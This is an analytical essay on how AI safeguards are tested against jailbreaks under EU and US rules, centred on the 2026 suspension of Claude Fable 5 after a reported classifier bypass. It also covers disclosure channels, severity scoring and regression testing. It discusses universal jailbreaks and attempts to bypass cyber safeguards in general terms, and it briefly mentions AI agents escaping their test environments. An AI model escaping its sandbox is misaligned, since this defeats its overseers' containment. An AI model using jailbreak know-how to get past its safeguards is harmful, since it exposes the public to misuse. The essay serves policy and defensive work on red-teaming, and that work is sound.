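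Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming only as an example of a method, so the Code does not require a person to attack the model. If a developer's scenario covers people who copy published jailbreaks, a good automated suite might be enough. If it covers skilled jailbreakers, the developer would have to show that its software matches them. Nobody has published such a comparison for a current model with all its safeguards active, so in practice the developer would need human testers.

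#### Outside testers under the Code

Besides running their own tests, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. An evaluator is independent only if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not qualify. An outside evaluator may still use only software, so outside testing doesn't guarantee that any person attacked the safeguards.

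The Code allows two exemptions. One applies to a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Its benchmark scores can exceed the reference model's only by small amounts that don't materially raise the risk, and no known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, can materially raise the risk. This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the developer has already assessed. Qualifying for it is less suitable as evidence about safeguards, because any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. UK AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

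The other exemption applies when a developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint qualified evaluators. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Suppose four skilled people attack a model for eight hours on each of those days, or 640 hours, and find no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the result is still compatible with a rate as high as one jailbreak every 213 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker working full-time for eight weeks would have about a 78% chance of finding one. That chance would be higher in practice, because the 20 days also include designing the tests and analysing the results. A developer can therefore follow the Code's timetable and still have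 only weak evidence that the model resists persistent experts.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and generally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. They can delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. That exception would probably cover a working universal jailbreak that the developer hadn't yet fixed.

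#### What the regulator sees

Before releasing a model, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain much of what system cards leave out, including all relevant evaluation results, how the developer scored them, the resources it gave its testers, and the known limitations of its safeguards. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. The developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, similar to the defeaters in a safety case.

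The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples make it easier to notice when an attack success rate (ASR) is low because the judge is lenient. But the public won't see most of this material, so outsiders checking a misuse robustness claim still have to rely on the system card or the regulator.

### Enforcement since August 2026

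The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has enforced them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Another EU law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*).

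Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

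The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they included additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese. The Commission also sent these companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

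According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in November that the AI Act requires companies to use outside experts to test very capable models. This goes further than the text of Article 55, but it is roughly accurate for signatories of the Code, who accept outside testing. A company that hasn't signed could cite recital 114 to argue that internal tests are enough. But the Commission would judge that argument, and Virkkunen has said what it expects, so relying on internal tests alone would be risky.

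The Commission has also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments. These incidents were accidents, not misuse, and experts disagree about whether the Act covers testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported in October that the Commission had so far only requested information, without finding a breach or imposing a sanction. Nobody yet knows how much adversarial testing the Commission will consider enough.

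### Testing, disclosure and audit in the United States

American rules mostly leave the choice of tests to the developer. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, published drafts of its guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in July 2024 and January 2025. The drafts recommend red-teaming to find out whether malicious people could get past safeguards, but developers don't have to follow them. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and can't compel a company to submit one.

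California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for adversarial testing, but a developer that commits to such testing in its framework breaks the law if it skips it.

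The California law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called its safeguards robust because of a static test, while knowing that experts had broken them, might therefore be taking a legal risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A jailbroken model that helps a person hack step by step may fall outside that definition.

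New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord with President Trump that the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could also try no jailbreaks and still confirm that a company had followed its own testing procedure.

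| Rule | Legal duty to run adversarial tests? | Would automated tests alone satisfy it? | Must outsiders take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Possibly, if they reflect the state of the art | Not according to its text, but the Commission expects it |
| Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, and the tests must cover safeguards | For checks between full assessments; probably not where the scenario includes skilled attackers | Yes, with two exemptions |
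| NIST's AI 800-1 drafts | No, they only recommend red-teaming | Nothing to satisfy | No |
| California's law | Only if the developer's own framework promises them | Depends on the framework | No, but the developer must disclose how far they did |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general duty; the developer must publish its protocol | Depends on the protocol | No |
| White House accord | No | Nothing to satisfy | An outside auditor, by voluntary promise |

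### Standards that could fill the gap

Laws that refer to the state of the art need someone to say what it is. Three recent efforts offer partial answers.

#### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, introduced a draft of its jailbreak test in October 2025. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave each system harmful prompts twice, once plainly and once with publicly known jailbreaks. They call the drop in the share of safe answers the Resilience Gap. A system that safely answers 80% of the plain prompts and 60% of the jailbreak versions has a gap of 20 percentage points.

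Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower grade under attack. The gap between a model's safety scores with and without an attack helps show what a plain safety score leaves out, but a regulator couldn't use it alone, because a system that answers half of all harmful requests with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero.

The draft, version 0.5, had other limits, most of which MLCommons acknowledges. It used only English and single-turn attacks, and MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it didn't name. The 1,200 text prompts covered 12 kinds of hazard, from hate speech to indiscriminate weapons, so an overall grade is little evidence of how a system handles prompts about weapons. If the prompts were spread evenly, each hazard had 100, and a system with no failures on one hazard could still have a true failure rate of up to 3% on it.

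The automated judge was also unreliable, with a 17.1% false safe rate and a 29.7% false unsafe rate. MLCommons says these errors make it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. If the rates are shares of the truly harmful and truly harmless answers, a system that never gave a harmful answer would score only about 70%. If the rates were also the same with and without attacks, a true drop of 20 points under attack would appear as a drop of about 11.

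MLCommons planned lower error rates, more languages and named results for version 1.0, scheduled for early 2026, but didn't list multi-turn attacks among the improvements. In February 2026 it made an intermediate release that classified single-turn attacks by how they work, and stressed that this was not a benchmark. It made the classification partly for legal reasons, because an auditor can't tell whether an organisation's own informal collection of jailbreaks covers the important kinds. MLCommons also recommends checking the judge separately for each family of attack, since an average can hide a kind of jailbreak that the judge consistently misses.

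Goel and colleagues designed the benchmark to fit ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A developer could set a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard, refuse to release a model that exceeds it, and keep the prompts, settings and logs so that auditors can easily check the testing. But the standard concerns the management process, so a company could manage its testing well and still use weak attacks.

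#### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a frontier model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that other developers already use. A developer that falls short therefore can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

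FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, use it to decide which models need closer testing, and refer to it in international negotiations. These uses are sensible because they rely mostly on failing results. A model that fails is vulnerable to known methods, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also acknowledges that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI withholds some attacks, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the exact test.

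No developer has a defence against an attack that works on every developer's model, so a standard based on existing defences can't require one. Some of the universal jailbreaks that government experts find may be attacks of this kind.

#### GovAI's recommendations for biology

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, none legally binding, on what developers should report about biological safeguards. The first are meant to make results comparable. Developers would use shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block. They would also report in a standard way how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

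Reporting robustness in this way implies adversarial testing, though the published summary doesn't specify whether people or software should do it. A later recommendation asks developers to report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. A developer couldn't then keep citing a test that found no failures after someone had bypassed the safeguards. The last two recommendations cover trusted access for vetted scientists, with additional oversight if the developer relaxes restrictions for them.

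GovAI's summary acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It also asks for results by category. Publishing these could reveal which category is worst defended, so developers might give them to a regulator and publish only the overall figure.

### Whether to require adaptive or human testing

None of these rules explicitly requires skilled people to attack the safeguards before release. The best argument for such a requirement is that human attackers succeeded in every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' study, including those where the automated search failed. The study's recommendations on adaptive and human attacks are for researchers, but a regulator could adopt them for models whose release depends on safeguards.

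Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, welcomed the Code's external evaluations for different reasons. It argues that assessing a model takes a broad range of expertise, and that the public will trust the results more if someone other than the developer produces them. Both reasons support using outside evaluators, whether they attack the model by hand or with software.

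*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them, including the evaluation results. The AI Office could verify automated tests easily by rerunning a developer's attack software on the released version, but verifying a month of human red-teaming would be much harder.

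A developer could meet a rule that required only "human red-teaming" by hiring ten inexperienced people for an afternoon. A better rule would require adaptive attacks, up to a stated level of effort, on the version customers will use, by testers who have already broken a comparable system. Software could also qualify as a tester if it had broken a comparable system.

### Objections

During the drafting of the Code, industry critics objected that giving outside evaluators ample time, computing power and largely unrestricted access went well beyond current practice. The fees need not be large. At a hypothetical rate of €1,000 a day each, four specialists would cost €80,000 for 20 days. But a developer would need this testing for each field and again after major changes, and the strongest claims require far more hours. Delaying a release could cost a large company more than the testing.

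Money doesn't solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. Virkkunen said that evaluating the most advanced models takes a very high level of talent and expertise, as well as enough time. Few people understand both jailbreaking and biology, and many of them already work for developers or government institutes. If several companies prepare releases in the same month, some may not find evaluators within the Code's 20-day search. Exempting them is reasonable in that case, but the exemption could become routine, so a regulator should ask whether the developer offered realistic pay and access.

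Making a benchmark a condition for selling a model also gives developers a reason to train the model to pass it. One model that Rahman and colleagues tested had learned to resist a familiar style of attack but not a new one, and a rule based on the familiar attack would have rewarded that training. Keeping the test attacks secret reduces this problem, as does requiring methods that have recently worked on other models. Companies reasonably dislike both measures because they make it harder to know beforehand whether a model will pass.

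Compulsory testing also creates dangerous material. The samples in a Model Report may include working jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced, which would make the AI Office's files useful to an attacker. Outside evaluators need access to models without safeguards, and each additional team increases the risk of a leak. The Code requires evaluators to have security procedures and protect confidential information, and the Act requires the authorities to keep information confidential. A regulator could reduce the risk further by reading the most hazardous samples on the developer's premises.

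Small developers face the same fixed costs with less money. The Code lets them shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, but they still have to test. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small company can release a capable model, and people who want to misuse AI will look for the models with the weakest safeguards. It would be fairer to base testing requirements on what the model can do without safeguards and to subsidise the tests, for instance by having a public institute run them.

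Relief of that kind wouldn't help a developer, large or small, that publishes its model's weights. The Code lists fine-tuning among the attacks that safeguards must withstand and directs developers to consider their release strategy. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so more jailbreak tests of the hosted version would provide almost no evidence about the downloaded copy. The developer would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without safeguards, or keep the weights private.

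## Responding when a safeguard is broken after release

Release exposes a safeguard to far more people than any test does. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to get past its safeguards. That is 10,000 hours, nearly three times as long as participants spent in Anthropic's public demonstration of its classifiers. Most of these people are less skilled than hired testers, but a developer should still expect some to succeed and decide beforehand how to respond. The developer has to reproduce the break, judge how much it unlocks and how much that helps an attacker, fix the weakness, retest the safeguards and revise its public claims.

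### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had red-teamed the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually. It also wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find, and relied on monitoring to catch whatever got through.

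According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

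Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

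### What the two sides disagreed about

The directive gave no specific reason, so outsiders have to infer the government's reasoning from officials' remarks, many of them anonymous. The White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest on-the-record account. Tom's Hardware reports in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) that he said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

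Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the model had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would essentially halt new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer. Sacks replied that it is hard not to call a bypass serious when it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

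Anthropic and Sacks could both be right, because Anthropic was judging what the researchers had obtained and Sacks was judging what someone else might obtain with the same technique. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Such tests can show that the model helps, but not whether the technique would uncover difficult flaws that nobody has found yet, the ability Anthropic most wants to block. To answer Sacks, Anthropic would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find. Its public posts say the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but they don't describe such a test.

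Several other parts of the story also remain unverified.

| Open question | What is public | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did other companies find separate jailbreaks? | CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) refers to reports that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received one. | The companies' own reports |
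| What did the National Security Agency check? | *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed people could strip away the guardrails. | A summary of its method and results |
| Had a China-linked group used the bypass? | Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected so. Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks about the bypass. | A search of the model's usage records |

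Anthropic may be able to answer the last question itself. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days. The company has not published the result of any search of that data.

### Getting a report to the developer

Amazon could call the White House, but an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may struggle to reach anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

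Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement of their report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

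The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks may prevent researchers from warning a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without consent, even after the company has fixed it, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Both companies also grade reports against rubrics that participants can't see.

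Researchers outside the bounties face legal risk because looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Developers also have a reason to stay silent, because a record of a known weakness could help someone sue them for negligence. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most developers, but he reports that the developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own deadlines for fixes. He and Barton-Cooper would benefit from better treatment of people who report jailbreaks, but anyone can check the written terms they quote.

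Because of these obstacles, a developer without a working reporting channel can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that its safeguards are working. Some researchers publish their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell jailbreaks on the black market if no well-paid legitimate channel exists.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, however, and doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

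Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading rubric and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each developer took to fix it. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

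A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many products, which would make it a target for theft. It would also have to set one publication date for developers that fix jailbreaks at different speeds, and publishing once the fastest had finished would expose the others. Holding only the prompts that graders need, and publishing statistics before methods, would reduce both risks.

### Reproducing the break

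The developer must first check whether the report describes a real break and, if so, which safeguard layer failed. It needs the original inputs, the product version, the type of account and the model's full answers. It should then repeat the attempt many times, because a model's answers vary. If an attack that worked once for the researcher fails in 20 repeats, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% per try.

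Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an alarming answer in a screenshot may have come from Opus 4.8. The developer should check which model produced the answer before deciding that a safeguard has failed.

The same check matters for independent researchers' claims. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a jailbreak of Fable 5 claimed by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, as "alleged". Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls, and that Anthropic said the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers. In mid-June, CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that outside research had found no way around the safeguards against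 hacking, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. The public claims are therefore unconfirmed. To confirm one, an independent tester would have to repeat the method on a fixed set of requests across a whole field and compare the answers with those of an unprotected model.

### Grading how serious it is

After reproducing a break, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

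Assessors start with capability gain, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools already available. If the gain is zero, they stop and grade the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the scores for breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The sum sets a minimum level, which they can raise if, for example, the weakness will take a long time to fix or becomes worse in combination with another open finding.

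If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, however easy it is to repeat. If the technique also exposed flaws that only Mythos could find, the finding could rank near the top, since almost anyone could use the technique. The dispute about severity therefore depends on the score for gain. In the draft, the developer assigns that score, although it has an interest in a low one.

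Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known, simple jailbreak that gives novices slightly more help than they could find elsewhere might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, totaling 13. A secret technique that lets experts find flaws no other tool can find might score 4, 1, 2 and 0, totaling 7. Many people would worry more about the second. The assessor can correct this by raising the grade, but doesn't have to.

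A jailbreak's severity grade should also include a date, because grades can change. Anthropic gives discoverability a score of zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and the maximum score when it is public, so a leak can quickly raise the grade. The score for capability gain falls as competing models improve.

Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. CVSS scores became a common way to describe severity, but they leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. A jailbreak scale has the same gap, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems.

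Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale. It favours OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, but a scale run by the developers it grades would still do little to settle a disagreement like the one in June.

### Fixing and retesting

Before a fix is ready, a developer can suspend accounts that used the technique, tighten its classifiers, restrict access to vetted users or withdraw the model. The commentator Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks that Fable 5 was not jailbroken but that Anthropic should have taken it down anyway. A short voluntary pause makes sense when a developer doesn't yet know how far a break extends and the worst case is severe. But if every disputed report led to a pause, a competitor or a prankster could take a product offline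 just by reporting a break. Developers should therefore decide before release what evidence would trigger a pause and how long the pause would last.

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't give the number of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says that the few remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need, and 50 attempts would also give the monitors many chances to notice. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show whether the fix stops related ones.

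Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's post doesn't give the hours of testing, the access conditions or the findings. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, which the post doesn't claim.

Moussouris had warned that blocking this behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders, who need it to repair faulty code and check that the repairs work. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. The next version, Fable 5.1, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which brings the company closer to the defenders' position.

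On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and on the release of future models, and report malicious activity.

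Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will give government partners early access to models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards with them for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. None of the published terms sets a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of testing hours or a deadline for fixes, so the two sides could have the same argument again if someone finds another narrow jailbreak.

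### Testing every day

A fix can stop working without anyone noticing. A later update may undo it, a new product may connect to the wrong classifier, or a setting may change. Automated testing is well suited to catching these regressions because it can rerun the same attacks every day and compare the results.

Suppose a developer replays 1,000 known attacks a day, of which about five normally succeed, and sets an alarm for 13 or more successes. If the replays are independent, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once every 500 days. If an update raises the success rate from 0.5% to 2%, the alarm has a 96% chance of sounding the same day. If the rate only doubles, the chance is 21% each day and about 80% within a week. A person who tried a few attacks after each update would probably miss both changes.

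The replays should go through the same interface as customers' requests. A deployment error in Anthropic's first bounty let through the start of a flagged answer, and a test of the classifier alone wouldn't have caught it. A test of the complete product could also reveal a problem like the configuration fault that kept AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

The daily run should also include harmless requests, since a classifier that has started to block ordinary coding is faulty too. When a developer changes its policy, someone has to relabel the tests. Fable 5.1 is allowed to find vulnerabilities, so a run that still counted this as a violation would raise false alarms.

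A replay suite mostly measures whether old fixes still work, and after a year of fixes it may find no successful attacks every day while new jailbreaks circulate. A developer can keep it useful by adding each newly reported jailbreak and having an adaptive attacker search for variations of it. In 2025, the institutes' software turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers into a universal one this way. As with any test set, the developer should keep some of the variations out of training.

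### Revising the published claim

A break after release refutes some claims but not others. The table applies Amazon's finding to four of Anthropic's statements about Fable 5.

| Anthropic's claim | Effect of Amazon's finding | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No tester has found a universal jailbreak | None | One confirmed universal jailbreak |
| Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks | Supports it, if the finding counts as a jailbreak | Practically nothing |
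| The cyber safeguards are "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break | Weakens it, unless the model gave only help that was harmless anyway | People with modest skill getting help the safeguards are meant to block |
| Fable 5 gives attackers no unique abilities | None, if weaker models match the results | A technique that makes Fable 5 find flaws other available models can't |

The claim that some jailbreaks will occur is probably true, but if a developer says only that, no jailbreak can ever count against the claim. The developer also needs to state a limit on how much help a jailbreak gives, to whom, and after how much effort.

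Suppose a developer claims that a novice with ordinary accounts needs at least 40 hours to get useful help with an intrusion. The claim is false if a student with no special training gets that help in two hours. If an expert with inside information gets it in six hours, the claim holds until the expert publishes a method that novices can use.

The developer should then publish a dated correction beside the original claim, giving the affected versions, the severity grade and who assigned it, the time from report to fix, and the testing done since. The correction can leave out the attack method. Testers spent their thousands of hours on Fable 5 before Anthropic added the new classifier, so a claim about the safeguards customers received in July needs separate testing.
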